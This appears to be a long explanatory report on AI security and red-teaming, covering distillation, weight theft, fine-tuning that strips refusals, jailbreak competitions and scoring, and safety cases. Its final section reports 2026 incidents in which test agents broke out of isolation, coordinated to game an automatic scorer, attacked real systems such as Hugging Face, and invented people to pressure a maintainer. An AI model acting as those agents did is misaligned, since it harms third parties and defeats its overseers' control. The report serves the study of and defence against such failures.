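Even a programme with excellent vetting can expect an insider case if it is large enough. The News International's *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here* reports that Google plans to add hundreds of partners. This expansion would get the tools to more defenders but also raise the risk of an insider case.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but a competitor can do it too, using only accounts on the service. Although the copy won't be exact, it can acquire many of the original's abilities, and it won't have the original company's filters and account checks.

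In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. A cap on each account low enough to stop this would inconvenience ordinary customers. Anthropic instead has to work out that thousands of accounts belong together, for instance from payment details or the timing of requests.

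Anthropic says its newer techniques, which Fable 5.2 uses, cut the amount of data that distillers collected by 90 to 99 percent. One measure stops users from editing Claude's earlier context to extract its reasoning. The figure is Anthropic's own, and the company can count only the distillation it detects. The figure also measures the data collected, not the quality of the resulting copy. Someone copying one narrow skill may need far fewer answers than someone copying a general assistant.

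### Keeping the weights from thieves

Anyone who steals a model's weights has the model itself. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND defined five security levels by the kinds of attackers each should be able to stop. The scale is still useful, though it predates models that can find unknown security flaws by themselves.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources for one operation |
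|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state cyber agency on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable state agencies on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

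Even the top level doesn't guarantee protection, because RAND's description requires only a plausible claim to stop most such operations. RAND's researchers also thought companies would need help from national security agencies to reach that level.

Anthropic said that the ASL-3 security standard it activated in May 2025 was meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders. The standard excluded sophisticated insiders and states that target Anthropic specifically. This is roughly RAND's third level with part of the insider threat left out. In its safety framework of the same year, Google used RAND's levels as recommended targets, which doesn't mean its systems had reached them. Both are the companies' own statements rather than outside measurements, and both are older than the models that a thief would want today.

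One of Anthropic's 2025 measures limits how fast data can leave the part of the network where the weights are stored. This slows theft because the weights are so large. One terabyte of weights would take a little over two hours to transfer at one gigabit per second, but about three months at one megabit per second. Text is so compact that the slower connection could still carry tens of thousands of tokens of answers every second. Such a limit is security by design in the structural sense, because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising the thief. However, it works only if it applies to every route out of the network and nobody can carry out a disk containing the weights.

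### When anyone can download the weights

Some developers deliberately publish their models' weights. Researchers can then study the model, businesses can run it without sending data to anyone, and no supplier can withdraw it. These benefits come from people having their own copies, which also means the developer can no longer restrict access. The developer has no accounts to close or logs to review, and users can leave out any filter they don't want. If somebody later finds a dangerous ability, the developer can publish a safer version but can't recall the copies people already have.

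A copy of a model includes its refusal training, but further training can remove it. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, did this with one graphics processor and a budget of less than $200. The 70-billion-parameter model then refused about 1 percent of harmful requests on two tests and kept its general abilities. The original training had taught the model which requests to refuse but had not removed the knowledge needed to answer them.

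Closed models have the same weakness if customers can train them. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues used OpenAI's own training service to remove most of the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. They also found that ordinary, harmless training data could weaken refusals by accident. A company that runs such a service can inspect the data and test the resulting model before the customer uses it, but nobody can do that for a model on somebody else's computer.

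### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If the problem is that a model still has the knowledge, a developer can try not to teach it in the first place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. They removed text on subjects relevant to biological weapons from some models' training data and left it in for others, so they could compare models that were otherwise alike.

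The filtering had two stages. A list of terms flagged documents that might be relevant, and a trained classifier then decided which of those to drop. Because the first stage needed little computation and cleared most documents, the filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. They also substantially resisted attempts to restore that knowledge by training them on the missing subject, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. They withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by existing methods applied after the main training. This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard can keep working after a model's weights are released.

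The result was still measured with the attacker limited to 300 million tokens, about 0.05 percent of the original training data, and an attacker with more text and computing power could go further. The test questions measured knowledge, not whether anybody could make a weapon. The models were also small by current standards, and a much more capable model might work out some of what it was never taught.

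The most serious limit, which the researchers tested themselves, is that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if somebody put it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore helps most against a novice who doesn't know what to look for, and least against someone who already has the right documents and wants help understanding them.

Filtering also suits some subjects better than others. A developer can leave out much of the specialised literature on dangerous viruses and still have a good general assistant. But hacking draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming, and a model without that knowledge would be useless to most programmers. The decision is hard to reverse because a developer who filters out too much may have to repeat expensive training, whereas they can replace a misjudged output filter in weeks.

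### How much time does restriction buy?

Restrictions on a closed model matter little for a given ability once an open-weight model has it too. In October 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about three months behind the best models on average. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute estimated the gap at four to eight months. Both estimates concern general ability, so the gap in hacking or biology could be longer or shorter, and the numbers may have changed a year later.

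This lag is the most time that a restriction can normally buy, because attackers have other ways to get the ability sooner. Their wait is roughly

wait = min(*o*, *t*, *d*, *r* + *j*)

Here *o* is the time until an open-weight model catches up, *t* the time until somebody steals the weights, *d* the time until somebody distills a good enough copy, *r* the time until the company releases the model broadly, and *j* the further time until somebody gets past the public version's safeguards. Suppose an open-weight model takes six months to catch up, the company releases its model after two weeks, and a jailbreak appears a week later. If nobody steals or copies the model sooner, attackers wait three weeks. A longer period of approved access or a better filter would lengthen that wait, but slowing down open-weight developers would not.

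Flynn, Google's vice president for security and privacy, defends the head start with much the same argument as the UK AI Security Institute's "adaptation buffer". He says Google's tools can produce tested patches in minutes instead of weeks. Somebody still has to install them. A browser maker can update most of its users within days, so a three-week head start could be very useful to it. But a hospital may have to wait for the manufacturer of a scanner to approve the change, which could make the same three weeks nearly useless.

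Even a six-month delay in the spread of a dangerous ability is short for biology, where vaccines, stockpiles and better screening of DNA orders can take years. Such a delay is therefore worth less there than in computer security. That strengthens the case for measures such as data filtering, which could lengthen the open-weight lag in biology if all the leading open-weight developers use them.

### Defenders who can't get the tools

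The main objection to restricted access is that it keeps useful tools from people who need them. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates on the leading models. Criminals can avoid applying for access by using a stolen account or an uncensored open-weight model.

Defenders without access could be at a substantial disadvantage. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results in finding vulnerabilities there. Anthropic also cites an unnamed security firm, which reported that every other leading model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. These are endorsements in a product launch, but if they are roughly right, defenders without access will miss flaws that others could find.

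Restriction also gives a few companies a lot of power. They decide which abilities are dangerous and whom to trust with them, and they sell the restricted product. Fortune reports that OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain US organisations, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), so a foreign hospital could not have obtained it however good its security was. Google promises to respond to "eligible partners who meet our criteria", which gives a rejected applicant little to dispute.

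Supporters of restriction can reply that defenders don't all need access to the model to benefit from it. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, every user who installs the update is safer. Companies can also offer only the useful part of an ability. Anthropic lets business customers outside its verification programme use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws. OpenAI is committing $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks and the volunteers who maintain free software, but so far these groups can only register their interest.

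This reply is convincing for widely used software whose makers have access. It is much weaker for a water company that runs its own old control system, because nobody else will look for flaws in it. The objection about power is also largely unanswered, since subsidies and scanning products still leave the AI company in charge of who gets what. A short restriction on the most dangerous abilities is justified when defenders are using the time to fix flaws. Such a restriction would be easier to defend if AI companies published their criteria, the share of applicants they reject and a date for reviewing each restriction, and let someone outside the company hear appeals.

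## What does a red-team test prove?

AI companies often justify a release by pointing to red-teaming, in which people try to make a system fail as an attacker would. The practice comes from the military and computer security. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes a red team as security experts or members of an organisation who plan and carry out attacks on that organisation, within limits that prevent lasting damage. Sometimes a "blue team" defends against the attacks. In AI, the term covers anything from an afternoon of trick questions to a program that sends thousands of prompts overnight.

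### Five kinds of test

| Kind | Who attacks | Access and time | What outsiders usually learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert testing | The company's staff or hired specialists | Whatever the company allows, often until the launch date | A summary and some examples |
| Automated attacks | A program, often guided by experts | Thousands of attempts, sometimes with access to the filters' scores | Success rates |
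| Bug bounty | Outside researchers | Usually a customer's access, for weeks or indefinitely | Some of the successes |
| Public competition | Anyone who signs up | Often anonymous models and simulated tools, for a few weeks | Success rates, sometimes the attacks themselves |
| Government testing before release | Experts at a public institute | Whatever the developer grants, sometimes with safeguards off | Selected findings |

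The meaning of a red-team result depends on how much access the testers had to the system. A tester who can switch off a filter or see its scores will find weaknesses much faster than a customer would. A clean result is therefore more reassuring if the testers had that access, and a successful attack is more worrying if they didn't.

Government testers may also be measuring a model's capabilities rather than its safeguards. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate the model's cyber capabilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when nothing stops it, not how hard it is to get past the safeguards. A company that says government experts tested its model may mean either kind of test.

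Bug bounties are harder to interpret, because nobody knows how many people tried. If no reports come in, the safeguards may be strong, few researchers may have tried, or somebody may have succeeded and kept quiet. Many developers don't have a way to receive reports. According to Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete way to report jailbreaks.

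### Microsoft's hundred products

Microsoft's AI red team, set up in 2018, had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) breaks each finding down into the system, the actor, the methods, the weakness and the impact. The actor can be a scammer or an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident, so the scheme also covers harm without an attacker.

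Their first lesson is to start from the possible harm and work backwards. The same model poses far more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps with a short story. Testers also need to know what the model can do. A small model that can't read encoded messages won't follow instructions encoded in them, so testing it with encoded attacks is probably a waste of time. A more capable model can be easier to attack, because a model that follows instructions well may also follow an attacker's.

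Simple methods often worked as well as mathematically optimised attacks, and sometimes better. One model that reads images usually refused harmful requests in text but often complied when they were in an image. In another operation, the red team extracted private user data by combining weaknesses in several parts of a product, a route that a test of the model alone would have missed.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also distinguish red-teaming from benchmarking. A benchmark gives every model the same tasks, which makes scores comparable, but it covers only harms that somebody has already defined. A red team can look for new ones. Microsoft's team, for example, connected a jailbroken model to speech software to test whether it could run a phone scam from start to finish. The team uses its own automation tool, PyRIT, to test more widely, but considers human judgement crucial.

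These lessons come from the experience of people who test their own employer's products. They are believable partly because the last one is that the work of securing AI systems "will never be complete". The red team only identifies problems, and the product teams are responsible for fixing them. A company can therefore truthfully say that it red-teamed a product thoroughly even if it fixed very few of the problems found.

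### What finding nothing is worth

A successful attack proves that the tested version has a weakness, and others can check this by repeating the attack. Finding no weakness proves much less, because it is evidence only about attacks like those the testers tried.

Suppose testers make 1,000 independent attempts and none succeeds. By the 3/*n* rule, they can say with 95 percent confidence that an attempt has at most about a 0.3 percent chance of working. But if the true rate is 0.3 percent, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts succeeds at least once with probability

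1 − 0.997^1,000 ≈ 95 percent

When a test finds nothing, the 95 percent upper limit on the success rate per attempt is the rate at which the testers had only a 5 percent chance of finding nothing. At that rate, anyone who makes the same number of attempts has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. So however many attempts the testers make, a clean result can't rule out that an equally persistent attacker would probably succeed.

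Stronger claims need far more testing. To show that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has at most a 5 percent chance of success, testers need about 58,000 attempts without a single success. To show that the chance of any success among 100 such attackers is at most 5 percent, they need about 5.8 million.

All of this assumes that attempts are independent, which they rarely are, because testers repeat themselves. If their 1,000 attempts consist of 20 ideas in 50 wordings each, and the wording hardly matters, they have in effect made 20 attempts, and the upper limit is about 14 percent per idea.

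Attackers' attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from each refusal. They may also try an approach that never occurred to the testers, and failed attacks using other approaches, however many, aren't evidence about that one. Red teams can reduce this problem by adapting as attackers do, and by reporting how many different approaches they tried and how long skilled people worked on each.

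In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI published a real example of a red-team test finding nothing. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the nonprofit collected more than 60 published jailbreak techniques and combined them into 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided attacks on each of four models. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if the attack worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons.

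| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random attacks | From expert-guided attacks | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | "Above $14,200" |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | "Above $14,200" |

The expert-guided attacks produced many more jailbreaks with half as many attempts, so the number of attempts is a poor measure of how thorough a test was. The comparison between the four models is convincing because FAR.AI ran the same attacks on each under the same conditions.

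The zeros are weaker evidence. The UK AI Security Institute did find universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, and FAR.AI used publicly documented techniques, which developers have had time to defend against. FAR.AI calls its standard "a floor, not a ceiling", and that is the right way to read the result.

The cost estimate for the two stronger models is also higher than the evidence supports. FAR.AI apparently spent about $14,200 on each without finding a universal jailbreak, and concluded that finding one costs more than that. But if the average cost were only $4,700, a $14,200 search would still find nothing about one time in twenty. The results therefore support a lower limit of about $4,700, which is still some 80 times the cost for Grok.

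### The 2025 agent competition

A competition can bring in more kinds of attack than a small team would think of. From March 8 to April 6, 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a competition to attack AI agents, with sponsors that included the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Zou and colleagues describe it in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025).

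Nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models from eight developers for $171,800 in prizes. In each of 44 scenarios, they tried to make an agent with simulated tools break a rule. In one, an assistant with access to medical records must not reveal another patient's file, just as the shop's assistant must protect its customer data. The participants didn't know which model they were attacking, but they got feedback in real time. An AI system judged each attempt, and experts from the British and American government institutes could settle appeals.

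The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 of them, or 3.4 percent, succeeded. The average success rate per user session was 12.7 percent. The success rate per forbidden behaviour was 100 percent, because participants got every model to break every rule. A vendor would presumably quote the lowest figure and a critic the highest, though all three describe the same month of attacks.

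Agents were much easier to mislead through material they read than through conversation. Attacks planted in that material succeeded in 27.1 percent of sessions, compared with 5.7 percent for direct messages. For forbidden actions, the rates were 36.8 and 4.2 percent. A developer who tests only what users type would miss most of this risk.

Attacks that beat the more robust models usually worked on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. If a company backs up one model with another from the same family, the same attack may beat both. Zou and colleagues found little consistent relation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack.

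The researchers turned 4,700 of the successful attacks into a benchmark and ran it on 19 models, two of which had not been in the competition. With one attack per behaviour, the models broke between 20 and 60 percent of the rules. With ten, most models broke nearly all of them. But every attack in the set had already succeeded before, so the benchmark measures how exposed a model is to attacks that others have refined, and an attacker starting from scratch would need more attempts.

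The competition mainly tested whether agents obeyed their policies when someone tried to talk them out of it. It didn't test structural controls, such as a tool that returns only the logged-in patient's records.

Some newer models appear to do better. In Gray Swan's latest prompt injection test, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 percent of the time within 15 attacks, and an open-weight Nvidia model 94.3 percent of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The attacks differ from those of 2025, so comparing the results doesn't measure how much resistance has improved. Low rates still call for caution because attackers can try repeatedly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra will succeed at 1.4 percent. If attempts were independent,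 an attacker who made 100 of them would have about a 76 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

### The charge of security theater

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer and colleagues asked whether red-teaming was a complete solution or "security theater", which makes people feel safer without making them safer. They compared six exercises: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, Anthropic's on two versions of Claude, and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON.

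The exercises varied widely in purpose, in method, in what the organisers disclosed and in what they did with the results. An outsider therefore learned very little from knowing that a company had red-teamed its model. Feffer and colleagues thought that red-teaming could be valuable but that presenting it as a cure for every risk came close to theater. They drew up questions for the organisers of future exercises to answer.

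Feffer and colleagues found their cases through news stories and public reports, and they acknowledge that companies don't disclose all their methods. Companies may well do better work in private, but a buyer has no way to take that work into account.

In 2024 a buyer could seldom compare the safeguards of two developers, because each described its own in different terms. Public testing has improved since then. Gray Swan's prompt injection contest is now a regular event, held six times between late 2025 and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A newer three-week bounty targets the agent software that companies deploy. Gray Swan's tracker holds reports on 78 models. MLCommons (2026), which develops shared AI benchmarks, has made attacks that others can audit and reproduce a priority for its jailbreak test.

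Companies' own testing has changed less. Much of the leading developers' evaluation data is still private, as Gray Swan (2026) pointed out when it launched the tracker, and developers still largely decide for themselves which result would stop a release. Calling red-teaming theater is no longer fair to the best public tests, but it is as fair as it was in 2024 when a developer says only that a model underwent "extensive red-teaming."

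### Scoring a jailbreak

When testers find a jailbreak, somebody has to decide how serious it is. Conventional software has a standard for this, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Anthropic proposed a similar scale for jailbreaks in July 2026, drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*. By early November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, had published version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework.

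The Forum's framework gives a jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3. The first two measure severity and the others likelihood. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the ends of each scale:

| Factor | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing tools or models already offer | About what the model could do with no safeguards |
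| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it throughout | A novice can start it and let it run |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a lot of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts most, because it sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rating. Suppose one jailbreak gets a model to find new software flaws as well as it would without safeguards (3), but it works for only one kind of program (1), needs an expert to steer it (0), and takes months of costly searching to discover (0). Another is a public trick that any novice can use for many tasks (3, 3 and 3), but it produces only attack tools that are already on sale (0). Adding the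 scores would give the first jailbreak 4 points and the second 9, even though the second gives an attacker nothing new. The rule on capability gain prevents that ranking.

Anthropic's draft works much the same way. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets the lowest of five levels, whatever its other scores. For any other jailbreak, the sum of the four scores determines a provisional level. The assessor can raise that level, for example if developers have no quick way to block the jailbreak, but can't lower it.

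In both schemes, the baseline changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have scored high, because no other tool could find it. The same model behavior would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

This is a sensible way to decide what to fix first, but the ratings are easy to misread because they measure how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers already have. A jailbreak's rating could fall from "high" this year to "low" next year because an open-weight model has acquired the same ability, even though the developer's safeguards are no better and the world is probably more dangerous.

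The framework covers only cyber jailbreaks, so it can't rank one that helps with nerve agents or fraud. None of its four factors counts how many models a jailbreak works on, either. A rival scheme, 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, counts the models and vendors affected, on the grounds that a method that breaks ten models is far more dangerous than one that breaks only one. Attacks in the agent competition often carried over from one model to another, which supports that view.

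The four factors also don't describe the product around the model. Kumari reports in *Explained* that, in Microsoft's view, the severity of an incident depends on its consequences, such as unauthorised access, and not on the jailbreak technique alone. The same jailbreak could be trivial in a chatbot with no tools and disastrous in an agent that can make payments. The framework also rates jailbreaks one at a time, so it can't show how many more a model has.

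The Forum is taking comments until December 21, 2026, and advises against relying on the framework before then. Even an imperfect common scale should help, because developers and outside testers often disagree. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, writes that developers listen to its findings but dispute how serious they are, set their own deadlines for fixes and don't promise to act.

### From a test to a safety case

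A severity score ranks one weakness, but a developer needs an argument about the whole system to justify releasing it. Other industries call this argument a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, takes its definition from a British defence standard, which calls for "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

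Google DeepMind distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't do the dangerous thing and so needs no special safeguards. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model can do it but argues that safeguards keep the risk low. An inability case has the same weakness as any test that finds no problem, because testers may have failed to bring out an ability the model has. The main evidence for a control case is red-teaming of the safeguards.

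Clymer and colleagues work through a control case for an imaginary developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025). The top claim is that the AI, with its safeguards, doesn't raise the risk of a large-scale harm above a set threshold. They break this into smaller, testable claims. A red team estimates how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer puts that estimate into a mathematical model of how many would-be attackers the effort would deter and how much the AI would help the rest. After release, the developer keeps updating the estimate so it can act before the risk crosses the threshold.

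A simplified version, with invented numbers, shows where the test enters:

extra disasters per year = *N* × *s* × Δ

Here *N* is the number of people a year who would seriously try, *s* is the share of them who would put in the effort needed to get past the safeguards, and Δ is the amount by which the AI raises each one's chance of success. Let *N* be 1,000 and Δ be 0.0004, and let the developer's threshold be 0.05 a year. Without safeguards everyone gets the AI's help, so *s* is 1 and the extra risk is 0.4, eight times the threshold. Suppose the red team needs 40 hours to get what an attacker would want, and only 10 percent of attackers would persist that long. The extra risk is then 0.04, which is below the threshold, so the case succeeds.

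If someone then publishes a jailbreak that works in an hour, *s* rises to 80 percent, and the risk runs at 0.32 a year until the developer fixes the problem. If the fix takes a month, the total for the year is about 0.063, which is above the threshold. If it takes a week, the total is about 0.045, and the claim still holds. The case therefore depends as much on the speed of repair as on the strength of the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues assume a reaction time of one month, which they call an arbitrary stand-in for what a developer can conservatively expect to achieve.

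The red-team result supports only one number in this argument, the 40 hours, and that number is too high if real attackers are more skilled than the testers. The other inputs are partly guesses about unknown attackers. But a critic can see each guess, change it and check whether the conclusion still holds, which isn't possible with a statement that testers found the risk acceptable.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) draw on the practice of safety-critical industries to argue that AI safety cases need new foundations. One difficulty in borrowing from those industries is that attackers deliberately look for a system's weakest point, whereas machine parts fail through wear. Past failure rates are therefore a less reliable guide to future failures when a system is under attack.

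In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for training as well. The month before, it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. It also put stricter limits on what its research systems could reach, because an unreleased model had connected to outside systems during a cyber test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

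A safety case for training would need different evidence from one for release, because nobody can red-team the finished model before it exists. Developers can test earlier models and versions saved partway through, but training may produce abilities that none of them had. The case would therefore have to rest mainly on containment, meaning evidence that the model couldn't leave its training environment or do much damage from inside it. Red teams could test this by attacking the environment from within, with the permissions the model will have. The case would also need to state in advance what would make the developer stop the run, because continuing is easy to justify once the money is spent.

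### Who tests, and what they tested

Testers are seldom completely independent of the companies they test. Gray Swan does private evaluations for AI developers. It says that it funds its public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control over them and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. It developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models the tracker rates. One of those models came last on prompt injection, so the partnership doesn't seem to have secured a good score. FAR.AI also tests models for developers before release. A government institute doesn't need developers' fees, but it still needs them to grant access where testing is voluntary.

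Testers who need a company's cooperation have a reason to avoid offending it. That doesn't make their results false, but readers have reason to ask who chose the scope of a test and who could have stopped its publication.

Even an independent result applies only to the version tested. Further training or a new system prompt, filter threshold or tool can change the outcome. The UK AI Security Institute did not get to check OpenAI's final safeguards for GPT-5.5. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models. It also committed to revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration raises the risk. The second commitment is more useful because a product can change many times in six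 months. Ideally, every significant change would trigger a new test using both new and old attacks.

The last difficulty is that a model may recognise a test from clues such as simulated tools, made-up names and oddly convenient files. This mostly affects tests of the model's own behaviour, because a filter that scores only the text will give the same text the same score whoever sent it. A model might behave better than it would in real use because its training rewarded good behaviour in similar tests, or it might break a rule it would otherwise follow because nothing in a simulation is real.

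The Frontier Model Forum has warned that developers may increasingly have to consider model abilities that make their assessments less reliable. It sees some promise in examining a model's internals, which might reveal whether the model is treating a task as a test. Testing deployed products, as Gray Swan's new bounty does, removes some clues that the model is being tested. Developers can also compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use. If it breaks a rule in 1 percent of test runs and 5 percent of similar real tasks, the 5 percent figure is the one to plan for, but developers can measure it only once the model is in use.

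## Did guardrails fail when AI agents reached real systems in 2026?

In 2026, AI agents under test got into computers belonging to real organisations. In every case with a detailed public account, the testers had deliberately switched off or reduced the content filters, so these cases can't show whether the filters work. Other safeguards were running and failed, including one company's network isolation and the models' own training.

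A safeguard fails if it is running and doesn't stop what it was built to stop. It is absent if somebody switched it off or never built it, and then an incident is not evidence of how well it works. Misconfiguration falls in between, because people believe the safeguard is protecting them when their own setup has disabled it. A headline about "failed guardrails" could refer to any of these, though each needs a different fix.

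### What the agents reached

In July, OpenAI used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could attack software. OpenAI intended the agents to work without contact with each other or the internet. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised board and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Two of the investigators work for the evaluation group METR and the third for Redwood Research. They believe the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents gained administrator-level access to some of Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

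OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. The tests used environments from Irregular, an outside testing firm. In one run, the fictional target shared its name with a real website, and the model attacked the real company. In another, the model uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that one of its models also broke into a real website during an Irregular test, again because a fictional target had a real domain name.

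The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had seven models attack two simulated networks in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the worst case, an agent running Claude Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

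| System | Setting | State of safeguards | What it reached | How people noticed | How long that took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own hacking test | Filters off; isolation on but failed; no live monitoring of the agents' reasoning | Hugging Face's live systems, private data and code; accounts on other services | Hugging Face found the intrusion; OpenAI traced it after an alert about other activity | OpenAI: 9 days from the start of the intrusion |
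| Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model | Anthropic's tests with Irregular | Filters and usual monitoring off; safety training on; isolation misconfigured | Three organisations, including several hundred database rows | Anthropic reviewed old transcripts | Roughly three to four months for the earliest |
| OpenAI model | Irregular's test | Safeguards reduced; isolation misconfigured | One website and its data | Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 | Not stated |
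| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | The institute's 122 runs | Filters off and internet on by choice; no live monitoring of the test | GitHub, other public services and real people | An alert about unusual network traffic | Up to 3 days, then about an hour to contain |
| OpenAI agent | Not stated | Not stated | Public and non-public files on Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Not stated | Not stated |

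The last row comes from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), which reports that Australia's prime minister confirmed the break-in in September. The Medicare case can't count as evidence for or against the safeguards unless we know what state they were in.

### Filters that were off

The testers disabled the filters because they were measuring capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic both say the safeguards on their released products would have caught or blocked what happened.

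OpenAI has some evidence that the safeguards in its coding product would have reduced the attacks. It replayed the agents' recorded actions through "auto-review", a second model that checks the product's risky tool calls, and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI also repeated the hacking test with the product's system prompt and surrounding software, and the agents' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1 percent of its earlier level. Both results are preliminary. A replay also can't show what an agent would have tried next if it had been blocked, and these agents were unusually persistent. Even a hundredfold reduction might have left about seven attackers out of 700, and in July a single agent found working Hugging Face credentials and passed them to the others.

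OpenAI adds that its production filters would have flagged the agents' output in this test as unsafe. This offers limited reassurance, because the assigned task was itself to break into software, so the filters would also have stopped the authorised work. Security firms with approved access to less restricted models can't rely on such a filter and need another way to keep their agents on the authorised target.

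Outsiders have done little to check these claims. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI on a scope that didn't include safeguards, and they didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their account, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note.

Safeguards that are on can fail too, as they did when a state-sponsored group used Claude for espionage in 2025.

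### Isolation that failed, and isolation that wasn't there

OpenAI's network isolation was a real safeguard, but it failed more than once. In May, agents in training runs reached the internet through the same shared package service that other agents used in July. An internal team observed some of the May activity around the time it happened. In late June, agents under test took administrator control of the service. OpenAI took it offline on July 5, rebuilt it with tighter limits and resumed the hacking tests on July 7. Agents reached the internet again the next day by a different route.

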